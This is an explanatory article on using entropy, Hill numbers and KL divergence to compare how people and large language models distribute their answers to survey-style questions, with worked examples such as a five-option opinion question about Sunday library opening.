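# Entropy and divergence as measures for comparing human and model responses

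## What is a response distribution, and what does its entropy measure?

Entropy and divergence are measures from information theory, the mathematical study of how much information messages carry. Entropy measures how spread out a single probability distribution is, while a divergence measures how far two distributions differ. Researchers now use both to compare people's answers with those of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They use these models as substitute survey respondents, characters in social simulations and sources of synthetic data, so they need to check how closely the models' output resembles what people would have answered.

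Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare whole sets of answers. Suppose 100 people respond to the statement "Public libraries should open on Sundays". Forty strongly agree, 30 agree, 15 neither agree nor disagree, 10 disagree and 5 strongly disagree. Their response distribution, the share of answers that falls on each option, is (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). A researcher then puts the same statement to a model 100 times, in a fresh conversation each time. The model answers "strongly agree" 10 times, "agree" 80 times and "neither agree nor disagree" 10 times, so its response distribution is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10, 0, 0).

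The two lists look alike, but the human one varies because 100 people differ, while the model's varies because one system generates text with some randomness. Treating that randomness as a stand-in for differences between people is an assumption. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) make it in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, but point out that other researchers interpret the same numbers as the model's uncertainty.

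The mode of a distribution is its most common answer, which is "strongly agree" for the people and "agree" for the model. The word can also mean any local peak, so a distribution with one cluster of supporters and another of opponents has two modes. Skew means lopsidedness, and it only makes sense when the options have an order. The human answers are skewed because they are concentrated at the agreeing end and become rarer towards disagreement. The tail is the set of rare answers, here the 15% who disagree or strongly disagree.

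### Getting a distribution out of a model

The library example used repeated sampling, a procedure set out in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026). The researcher runs the question N times with the same model, prompt and settings and no shared context, then divides the count for each answer by N. This works on any model that returns text, including commercial models whose internals are closed. If the answers are free text, someone must first group different wordings of the same answer, and that grouping becomes part of the measurement. Sampling can also miss rare answers. An option with a true probability of 1% will not appear in 100 runs more than a third of the time, so the zeros in the model's distribution above do not prove that it would never disagree.

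A quicker method is to read token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. If the options are labeled A to E, a researcher can read the probabilities of those five letters and rescale them to sum to 1, without sampling. This works well for short lists of lettered options but poorly for long lists. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, using a choice among 300 US airports. Airport codes can take several tokens each, so one distribution would need 300 to 900 passes through the model, and most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens.

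The remaining method is to ask the model to state the percentages itself. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example question "How much do you trust vaccines?", with four options from "a lot" to "not at all". A model might reply [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05]. In that study, the researchers ask three times, average the replies and rescale any that do not sum to 1. Researchers usually call the result a verbalized distribution.

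The three methods often give different distributions. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0.2, all 300 single answers were Chicago O'Hare. At 1.0, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, Chicago's other airport. When they had the same model state a distribution, it covered 34 or 35 airports. Entropy was 0 and 0.18 bits for the single answers, and 3.97 and 4.25 bits for the stated distributions. The comparison includes no human data, so it can't show which method is closer to real travellers. Part of the difference may also come from the task, since naming one likely destination is a different request from describing how preferences are spread across many travellers.

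Coin flips are a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Yet for five common families of distribution, it could correctly state the family and parameters at least 90% of the time. Larger models did no better at sampling from unfamiliar families. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had similarly found that token probabilities for biased coins were far from the bias given in the prompt, while stated percentages were much closer. Sampling was also much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips in one reply.

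On survey questions, the choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. Meister and colleagues measured the share of probability that would have to move between options for a model's distribution to match a demographic group's. For GPT-4, the average was 23% with stated percentages, 28% with a written sequence of 30 answers and 55% with token probabilities. Splitting the probability evenly over the options, without using a model, gave 36%. These results are for models from 2024, but later work also found that methods disagree. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that stated percentages and token probabilities had different most likely answers on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey.

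Stated percentages are not always best. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks for models, found them closer to human distributions than sampled answers for most general-purpose models, but sampled answers tended to be closer for models trained on behavioural data. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. Pavlovic and Poesio also found that sampling did better when GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether texts were offensive or abusive. They attribute this mainly to texts on which every human annotator agreed, where concentrating answers on one option is correct. Meister and colleagues, by contrast, had deliberately picked questions that divide people. How well a method does therefore depends partly on how divided people are, and an entropy figure for a model is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

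### Surprise and its average

Entropy is defined using the surprise of a single answer, which is log(1/p) for an answer with probability p. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. A certain answer has a surprise of 0 bits, an answer with probability one half has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The logarithm is used because the probabilities of two independent answers multiply, and taking logarithms makes their surprises add.

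Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by how often it occurs:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

An option that nobody chooses adds nothing to the entropy. If all 100 people give the same answer, that answer has a probability of 1 and a surprise of 0, so the entropy is 0. If they split evenly over five options, each answer has a surprise of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the entropy is also 2.32 bits, the maximum for five options. The entropy of the library question falls between these two values.

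| Option | Share of people | Surprise (bits) | Share × surprise | Share of model runs | Surprise (bits) | Share × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Agree | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Disagree | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.22 | 0 | – | 0 |
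| **Entropy** | | | **2.01** | | | **0.92** |

The rare answers are the most surprising, but they don't dominate the entropy because few people give them. The 5% who strongly disagree contribute 0.22 bits, less than half as much as the 40% who strongly agree.

Entropy in bits is hard to interpret when the subject is opinions. Garcia-Lorite and Merino raise 2 to the power of the entropy to get an effective number of answers, which is the number of equally popular options that would produce the same entropy. This number is 4.0 for the people and 1.9 for the model. Some papers use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the people's 2.01 bits equal 1.39 nats. Entropy figures from two papers can be compared directly only if they are in the same unit.

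Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, listed three properties that a measure of spread should have. It should change continuously with the probabilities. When all options are equally likely, it should rise with the number of options. If a choice is broken down into successive choices, the value for the whole choice should be the weighted sum of the values for the successive ones. Shannon proved that only the entropy formula has all three properties, up to the choice of unit.

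The library question illustrates the last property. Suppose the researcher first records only whether each person is on the agreeing side, a 70/30 split with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Among the 70 on that side, the split between "strongly agree" and "agree" has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Among the other 30, the split over three options has an entropy of 1.46 bits. Weighting these two entropies by each group's share and adding the first gives 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 1.46 = 2.01 bits, as before. If a survey merged the five options into "agrees" and "does not", it would lose the detail within each group, and the entropy would fall from 2.01 to 0.88 bits without anyone changing their mind.

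### Different numbers of options, and continuous answers

The maximum entropy depends on the number of options, so raw entropies are hard to compare across questions where that number differs. Two bits is the maximum for a four-option question but very low for a choice among 300 airports, where the maximum is 8.23 bits. Normalised entropy divides the entropy by the maximum for that number of options, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. In the library example, the people score 0.87 and the model 0.40. The stated distributions for the airport question, which looked very varied compared with the single answers, score about 0.5.

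The divisor should be based on the number of options offered, even if some are never chosen. In the library example, the model chose only three options, and dividing by the maximum entropy for three would raise its score from 0.40 to 0.58.

Some questions have no list of options. Asked how long their commute takes, people can give any value in a range, and the distribution becomes a curve, a probability density f(x). Shannon carried the formula over by replacing the sum with an integral, and the result now goes by the name of differential entropy:

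h = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx

Unlike discrete entropy, differential entropy depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. If commuting times are spread evenly over an interval of width w, their differential entropy is log₂ w. For a half-hour interval, that is −1 bit when time is measured in hours and 4.91 bits when it is measured in minutes. Shannon noted that in the continuous case the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system". An even spread over one unit of the chosen scale has zero differential entropy, so zero does not indicate unanimity. A single differential entropy is therefore a poor guide to how varied the answers are. The difference between two differential entropies is safer to interpret if both use the same unit, because switching from hours to minutes adds the same 5.91 bits to each. Taking logarithms of the answers, however, can change the two entropies by different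 amounts.

### As varied as people's answers, or the same answers?

Entropy is a popular summary for three reasons. It gives one number per question, so a researcher can average it over hundreds of questions or plot it against a setting such as temperature. It works for options with no natural order, such as airports or political parties, where a mean or standard deviation would be meaningless. And a researcher can compute it from a model's answers alone, without a human survey, as Huang and colleagues did for the airports.

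These conveniences arise because the formula uses only the shares, not the labels of the options or anyone else's distribution.

When human data exist, we can compare how varied the model's and people's answers are by computing the entropy gap, which is the model's entropy minus the human entropy on the same question. For the library statement, the gap is 0.92 − 2.01 = −1.09 bits, so the model's answers are much more concentrated than people's.

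Subtracting entropies cannot establish that the model and the people gave the same answers. That requires comparing the two distributions option by option. In this example, 40% of the people but only 10% of the model's runs chose "strongly agree", and 15% of the people chose a disagreeing option while none of the model's runs did. A negative gap means that the distributions differ, but a gap of zero doesn't mean that they match, because a model can have exactly the same entropy as people while favouring the options they reject.

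## How can distributions of different shape have the same entropy?

Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which answer has which, because each answer's term in the formula contains only its share. In the library example, the 40% who strongly agree contribute 0.53 bits, and they would contribute the same 0.53 bits if they all strongly disagreed. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, states the general rule that entropy is a function of the multiset of probabilities, meaning their values, including repeats, regardless of order.

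Each of the five options in the library question received a different share of the human answers, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign those shares to the options. All 120 distributions have an entropy of 2.01 bits, and in 96 of them the most common answer is not "strongly agree". Repeated shares reduce the number of distinct arrangements, so the model's distribution, (0.10, 0.80, 0.10, 0, 0), has only 30.

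Ecologists use entropy to measure how diverse a community of species is, and they want this property. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists it among their requirements as permutation symmetry, meaning that the order in which species are listed should not change the diversity. But a researcher who compares people with a model also needs to know which answers are common, even when the options have no natural order. If a model had the same shares as real travellers but swapped O'Hare and Midway, the two entropies would be equal.

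### Four arrangements of the same shares

The table below shows four of the 120 arrangements. The means and variances use a score of 1 for "strongly agree" up to 5 for "strongly disagree".

| Arrangement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Entropy (bits) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.39 |
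| Mirror image | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.01 | 3.90 | 1.39 |
| Two-peaked | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.01 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Single-peaked | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.01 | 2.75 | 0.99 |

In the skewed arrangement, 70% of people want the library open on Sundays and 15% don't. The mirror image reverses those figures. If people gave the skewed answers and a model gave the mirror image, the entropy gap would be zero, even though most people would favor Sunday opening and most of the model's answers would oppose it.

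In the two-peaked arrangement, half of the people agree, 45% disagree and almost nobody is in between. In the single-peaked one, 40% choose the middle option and 15% choose one of the two extremes. The two arrangements have the same entropy and similar means (2.85 and 2.75), so a researcher who reported only those two measures would find little difference between a polarised public and a moderate one.

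Variance does separate these two, because it accounts for the distance between options. It can rank distributions in the opposite order from entropy. An even split over all five options has an entropy of 2.32 bits and a variance of 2, while an even split between the two extremes has an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 4. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes the same contrast for models that sort cases into ordered classes. Some uncertainty measures peak when half the probability is at each extreme, and variance emphasizes that case especially heavily.

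Distributions of different shape can also have the same variance. The skewed arrangement and its mirror image both have a variance of 1.39. Syrjänen also gives two distributions over four options scored from 0 to 3, (0.19, 0.32, 0.30, 0.19) and (0.86, 0, 0.02, 0.12). Both have a variance of about 1.0, but their entropies are 1.96 and 0.67 bits.

Researchers who compare human and model answers look for such differences in shape. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which covers several survey datasets, counts the questions on which the model used fewer effective categories than people did and, separately, those on which the human answers had two peaks but the model's did not. Only the number of effective categories can be calculated from entropy.

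*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) uses entropy to check whether models spread their ratings over a six-point scale as evenly as people do. A model's entropy would be the same if all its ratings were reversed, so that the highest became the lowest. Information about where the ratings fall comes instead from the paper's correlations, which average 0.72 between pairs of models and 0.47 between models and people.

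### Different shares, same entropy

Two distributions can also have the same entropy when their shares are different. Suppose that in one group a quarter of the people choose each of four options and nobody chooses the fifth, which gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0). In another group, half choose one option and an eighth choose each of the others, which gives (1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8). No reordering turns one list into the other, but both have an entropy of exactly 2 bits:

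4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2

1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2

Giving one option half of the answers makes the distribution more predictable, which lowers the entropy, but spreading the remaining answers over four options instead of three raises it by the same amount. An option with half of the answers contributes 0.5 bits, the same as an option with a quarter of them, because the rarer answer is twice as surprising. *Shannon's entropy and its Generalizations towards Statistics, Reliability and Information Science* (2019), a review of the field, reports that Awad criticised this feature of the formula in 1987 and also objected that one cannot identify a distribution from its entropy.

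The two groups differ partly in the tail. If the fifth option were "strongly disagree", nobody in the group with four equal options would have chosen it, but one person in eight in the other group would have. A survey meant to find out whether anyone strongly disagrees would give opposite results for the two groups, even though their entropy is the same.

Different lists of shares can have the same entropy only if neither is consistently more concentrated than the other. Concentration can be compared by ranking the shares from largest to smallest and keeping a running total. For the group with a favourite option, the totals are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. For the group with four equal options, they are 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and 100%. The first group's total is higher at the first two ranks but lower at the fourth. If one distribution's total were never lower and sometimes higher, that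 distribution would be said to majorize the other, and its entropy would be lower.

### How many distributions share an entropy?

Five shares must add up to 1, so a researcher can choose four freely and the fifth follows. Fixing the entropy removes one more degree of freedom, which leaves a three-dimensional set of distributions with the same entropy.

With fewer options, one can draw this set. Each distribution over three options corresponds to a point in a triangle, with unanimity at the corners and the even split in the centre, and the distributions with a given entropy lie along a curve. With four options, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and the curve becomes a thin curved surface. Syrjänen plots both and picks out examples:

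- With three options and about 1.3 bits, one distribution is (0.07, 0.46, 0.47), where two options are nearly tied. Another is (0.11, 0.27, 0.62), which has a clear favourite.
- With four options and about 1.5 bits, one distribution is (0, 0.22, 0.38, 0.40), where nobody picks the first option. Another is (0.60, 0.24, 0.04, 0.12), where most people do.

The distributions with a given entropy form a set of isolated points only when that entropy is the maximum or zero. Only the even split has maximum entropy. Entropy is zero only when everyone gives the same answer, so there is one such distribution for each possible answer.

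With five options and an entropy of 2 bits, the most common answer can have a share of anywhere from 25% to 50%. If its share were below 25%, every answer would have a surprise of more than 2 bits, and so would the average, which is the entropy. If it were above 50%, the entropy would be below 2 bits even if the other answers were spread as evenly as possible. The two groups above are exactly at these limits.

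Adding a second summary number usually removes just one more dimension from the set of possible distributions, so distributions of different shape can still match on both numbers. Syrjänen proposes using entropy alongside a measure of sharpness, which applies the idea of the Gini coefficient for income inequality to ranked probabilities. In one example, three continuous distributions have an entropy of about 1.0 nats and two of them also have nearly the same sharpness, but plots of how their probability builds up still look different.

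### Answers on a continuous scale

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ. Its differential entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is 5.37 bits for a standard deviation of 10. Doubling the standard deviation adds 1 bit. The mean does not appear in the formula, so a bell curve centred on 30 has the same entropy as an equally wide one centred on 70.

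Now suppose instead that the public consists of two equal camps, one centred on 20 and the other on 80, each with a standard deviation of 5. Statisticians call such a combination of groups a mixture. Lee (2026), in *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions*, splits its entropy into two parts:

h(X) = h(X|C) + I(X;C)

Here X is a person's rating and C is their camp. The term h(X|C) is the average entropy within the camps, which is 4.37 bits. The term I(X;C), called mutual information, is the number of bits of information a rating provides about a person's camp. The two camps are equal in size and barely overlap, so you can almost always tell someone's camp from their rating, and I(X;C) is about 1 bit. The two terms add up to 5.37 bits, the same entropy as a single camp with a standard deviation of 10.

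Once the camps have separated, the distance between them has almost no effect on the entropy. Lee proves that the entropy of a mixture lies between h(X|C) and h(X|C) + H(C), where H(C) is the entropy of the camp labels. If both camps had the same centre, the entropy would be 4.37 bits. As they move apart, it rises by 1 bit and then levels off, because a rating can't contain more information about the camp than H(C), which is 1 bit here.

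| Distribution of ratings | Differential entropy (bits) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One camp centred on 50 | 5.37 | 10.0 |
| Two camps centred on 30 and 70 | 5.37 | 20.6 |
| Two camps centred on 20 and 80 | 5.37 | 30.4 |

When the camps are unequal in size, the maximum increase in entropy is smaller. A 90% to 10% split adds at most 0.47 bits, whichever camp is larger.

These ties have the same cause as those among the five-option distributions. *On the analysis of signals in a permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity* (2017) points out that ordinary entropy does not depend on the values of the answers, but differential entropy does. Stretching the scale changes differential entropy, but Syrjänen shows that rearranging a curve without stretching it has no effect. One can cut the curve into thin vertical strips and put them back in any order without changing its differential entropy. Sliding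 a camp to an empty part of the scale is a rearrangement of this kind.

Distributions with the same entropy can have different tails as well. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal and tails that thin out more slowly. Its entropy is log₂(2eb), where b is its scale parameter. This equals the entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ when b ≈ 0.76σ, and the Laplace's standard deviation is then only about 7.5% larger than the normal's.

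| Share of answers | Normal | Laplace with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5σ of the centre | 38% | 48% |
| Between 0.5σ and 2σ | 57% | 45% |
| More than 2σ away | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| More than 4σ away | 0.006% | 0.52% |

The Laplace distribution has about 80 times as much probability beyond 4σ as the normal distribution. In a survey of 10,000 people, the expected number of answers that extreme is about 52 under the Laplace distribution and less than one under the normal. So if a researcher uses a model to simulate unusual people, such as those who expect a financial crash, matching entropy is no evidence that the model produces enough of them.

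### Do other entropies help?

Shannon entropy is one member of a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi defined. The Rényi entropy of order q is

H_q = log₂(Σ p^q) / (1 − q)

and it approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. Raising 2 to the power of H_q gives the Hill number of order q, which extends the effective number of answers to the whole family. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, explains that a low q gives rare items more weight and a high q gives common ones more weight. According to *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025), four orders are enough in practice:

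- Order 0 counts the options that anyone chose.
- Order 1 is the effective number of answers based on Shannon entropy.
- Order 2 is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly drawn answers are the same.
- Infinite order is 1 divided by the largest share.

| Distribution | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8) | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
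| Library shares, in any arrangement | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The two 2-bit distributions are equally diverse only at order 1. At lower orders, the one with a favourite option counts as more diverse because it uses all five of its options. At higher orders, the one with four equal options counts as more diverse because no answer dominates. Leinster illustrates the same reversal with two bird communities, one with four species, including a very common one, and the other with three species in equal numbers. He argues that no single order is the right one. The choice depends on the purpose. For example, Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026) use order 2 in *COMET* to estimate the uncertainty of models that answer questions about images, partly because it suits open-ended questions whose possible answers nobody can list.

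Reporting Hill numbers at several orders therefore helps distinguish distributions with different tails, but it can't distinguish the 120 arrangements of the library shares, which have the same Hill number at every order. Leinster proves that two distributions with the same Hill number at every order must be reorderings of each other. The full set of Hill numbers determines the list of shares but not which answer has which share.

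Leinster and Christina Cobbold developed a version that also accounts for similarity between options. At order 2, it is 1 / Σ pᵢpⱼzᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of options, where zᵢⱼ is the similarity of options i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Suppose similarity halves with each step along the scale, so that "strongly agree" has a similarity of 1/2 to "agree" and 1/16 to "strongly disagree". The effective number of answers is then 2.25 for the two-peaked arrangement and 1.78 for the single-peaked one, which matches the intuition that a polarised public is more varied. However, it is 1.87 for both the skewed arrangement and its mirror image.

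Similarities based on distance cannot distinguish the skewed arrangement from its mirror image, however they are chosen, because reversing the scale leaves every distance between options unchanged.

### Undecided people and opposed people

A survey usually asks each person a question once and pools the answers. In one population of 100 people, everyone might be undecided about a yes/no question and say "yes" half the times they were asked. In another, 50 people would always say "yes" and 50 would always say "no". Apart from sampling noise, both populations give the same pooled distribution, (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Every divergence between the pooled distributions is therefore zero, so a divergence can't distinguish these populations, although it can distinguish a distribution from its mirror image.

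*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives a formula for pooled predictions from different versions of a model, and it applies equally to people. The entropy of the pooled distribution equals the average entropy of the individual distributions plus a term for how much the individuals disagree. This formula has the same form as Lee's formula for camps, with each person as a camp of one.

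| Population | Average individual entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Pooled entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half lean 90/10 to "yes", half lean 90/10 to "no" | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Half always say "yes", half always say "no" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A survey can distinguish these populations by asking everyone twice and recording each person's pair of answers, provided that people don't just repeat the answer they remember giving. Undecided people would give the four possible pairs equally often, so the pairs would have an entropy of 2 bits. People with fixed opinions would give only "yes, yes" or "no, no", for an entropy of 1 bit. Both entropy and divergence can detect the difference, but only if the survey recorded the pairs.

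Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, build on an experiment of this kind. Participants saw words such as "chalk" or "obligation" and chose, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with each. They did this twice for every word. One person's two choices were usually closer together than two different people's choices, so participants were not just drawing at random from a shared set of associations. An index based on the gap between these two distances averaged 15.82 for people. Murthy and colleagues then used each of ten language models to simulate groups of 150 participants, either by raising the temperature or by varying the text before the question, for example with a description of a person.

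In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) report that none of the models reached the human value on the colour task. Unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased the diversity of the models' answers more than descriptions of people did. The models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's best, so the result may not carry over to current systems, although the method does.

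The same problem affects the usual way of sampling a model, which is to repeat one fixed prompt. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, split the variance of human responses into variation within individuals and differences between them. They point out that repeating one prompt does not establish that the model has reproduced the differences between people. Even if the model's 100 answers to the library question had matched the human distribution exactly, they would have fit one respondent who keeps changing their mind as well as 100 people who disagree.

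Giving each simulated respondent a persona (a description of a particular person) makes answers differ between respondents, but not necessarily by the right amount. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes in the personas explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same attributes produced variation equal to 62% of the human variance, about three times as much. Judging by the study's figures, the model's answers still varied roughly nine-tenths as much as people's overall, so comparing only the overall spread would have suggested a fairly good match.

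The simulated respondents lacked variation among people with the same profile. Asking the models again with the same persona produced only 12% as much variation in their answers as the persona left unexplained in people's answers. Raising the temperature could close that gap, and the pooled entropy might then match the human figure. But it would also make each simulated person less consistent, and it would not create people who share a profile but consistently hold different opinions.

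## What does KL divergence add, and what does it cost?

The skewed answers to the library question and their mirror image have the same entropy, so telling them apart requires a measure that compares two distributions option by option. The best-known measure of this kind is Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options, the formula is

D(P||Q) = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

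where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to an option. The logarithm equals the option's surprise under Q minus its surprise under P. KL divergence is therefore the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when the answers come from P.

Suppose a researcher expects the mirror image, but people give the skewed answers.

| Option | Actual share p | Expected share q | p/q | Extra surprise (bits) | p × extra surprise |
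|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Agree | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1/3 | −1.58 | −0.16 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1/8 | −3.00 | −0.15 |
| **KL divergence** | | | | | **1.37** |

The entropy gap here is zero, but the KL divergence is 1.37 bits. Between the two-peaked and single-peaked arrangements, the divergence is 1.27 bits if the answers come from the two-peaked one and 1.35 bits if they come from the other. The order matters because KL divergence averages over the first distribution.

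### Evidence and code length

Kullback and Leibler (1951) presented *On information and sufficiency* as a generalisation of Shannon's definition of information. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, they were addressing the statistical problem of discrimination, that is, working out which of two populations some data came from.

The first way to read KL divergence is as the average evidence each answer gives for the true distribution over the other. A "strongly agree" answer is eight times as likely under the skewed distribution as under its mirror image, so it gives 3 bits of evidence for the skewed one, while a "strongly disagree" answer gives 3 bits against it. If the skewed distribution is the true one, answers favour it by 1.37 bits on average, so ten answers typically give 13.7 bits, or odds of about 13,000 to 1. Statisticians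 call p/q a likelihood ratio, so KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio.

The second reading comes from data compression, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses it to explain the measure. An efficient code gives short codewords to common answers. For the group with shares (1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8), the best code uses 1 bit for the favourite option and 3 bits for each of the others, which averages 2 bits per answer. If the answers actually come from the group with shares (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the same code averages 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3 = 2.5 bits. A code designed for this group would average 2 bits, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.5 bits per answer.

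### Cross-entropy and Gibbs' inequality

The 2.5 bits in this example are the cross-entropy, the average surprise of answers from P when someone expects Q:

H(P,Q) = Σ p × log₂(1/q)

KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, a result called Gibbs' inequality. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p for each option and averaging over P shows that −D(P||Q), in nats, is at most Σ (q − p), which can't be more than zero.

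If P is the human distribution, its entropy is the same for every model, so cross-entropy and KL divergence rank models identically on the same questions. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses cross-entropy as its main measure of how well image classifiers match the spread of human labels. It calls cross-entropy principled and also reports KL divergence.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence can move in opposite directions when the human data change. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts 60% of players in a game will defect and 40% will cooperate. In one experiment, exactly that happens, and the cross-entropy is 0.97 bits. In another, nine of ten players defect. The prediction is now wrong, but the cross-entropy falls to 0.80 bits because the players are more predictable. KL divergence removes this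 effect by subtracting the human entropy, and it rises from 0 to 0.33 bits.

### What the entropy gap leaves out

To see how KL divergence relates to the entropy gap, take the cross-entropy and split it into the entropy of Q and a remainder:

D(P||Q) = H(Q) − H(P) + Σ (p − q) × log₂(1/q)

If P is the human distribution and Q the model's, the first two terms are the entropy gap. The last term captures what that gap misses. For each option, it multiplies the human share minus the model's share by how surprising the option is under the model's distribution, then sums the results. The term is large when people often give answers that are rare for the model. In the mirror-image example, the two entropies are equal, so the last term accounts for all 1.37 bits of the divergence.

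The last term can also be negative, so the divergence can be smaller than the difference in entropy. If P is the model's original answers to the library question and Q is the people's answers, the difference in entropy is 1.087 bits and the last term is −0.213 bits, for a KL divergence of 0.874 bits.

Something simpler happens if Q is the even split over K options. Every option then has the same surprise, log₂ K, and the differences p − q add up to zero, so the last term vanishes:

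D(P||even split) = log₂ K − H(P)

Entropy thus always compares a distribution with the even split, not with human responses. Normalised entropy makes the same comparison on another scale, since it equals 1 − D / log₂ K, where D is the KL divergence from the even split.

All 120 arrangements of the library shares have a KL divergence of 0.31 bits from the even split, but they can still differ greatly from each other. KL divergence is also not a distance in the strict sense, because going through an intermediate point can never shorten a true distance. The divergence from the skewed distribution to its mirror image is 1.37 bits, but the two steps by way of the even split add up to only 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.68 bits, about half as much.

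On a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral, and KL divergence avoids the main problem of differential entropy, which is that it depends on the unit of measurement. Changing the unit multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Commuting times therefore give the same divergence in hours and in minutes. Two bell curves centred on 30 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, have equal differential entropy but a KL divergence of 8 nats, or 11.5 bits.

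### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers comparing people with a model have to decide which distribution comes first. Forward KL, D(human||model), averages over human answers, so it is high when people often give answers that the model rarely gives. Reverse KL, D(model||human), averages over the model's answers, so it is high when the model often gives answers that people rarely give.

Suppose 48% of the public strongly agree with a statement, 48% strongly disagree, and the three middle options get 1%, 2% and 1%. One model spreads its answers evenly over the five options. Another answers "strongly agree" 96% of the time and picks each of the other four options 1% of the time.

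| Model | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| One camp only | 2.22 | 0.89 |

Forward KL is lower for the even split because it gives reasonable probability to both camps. Reverse KL is lower for the second model because nearly all of its answers are ones that many people give, even though it leaves out almost half the public.

Forward KL is therefore suited to testing whether the model covers the answers people give, which matters if the model is standing in for survey respondents. Reverse KL is suited to testing whether the model's answers are ones people would give. That might be enough for a single character in a simulation, who has to be believable but needn't represent everyone. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), which simulates survey respondents, uses forward KL, computed for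 each question in each wave of the survey and averaged with equal weight.

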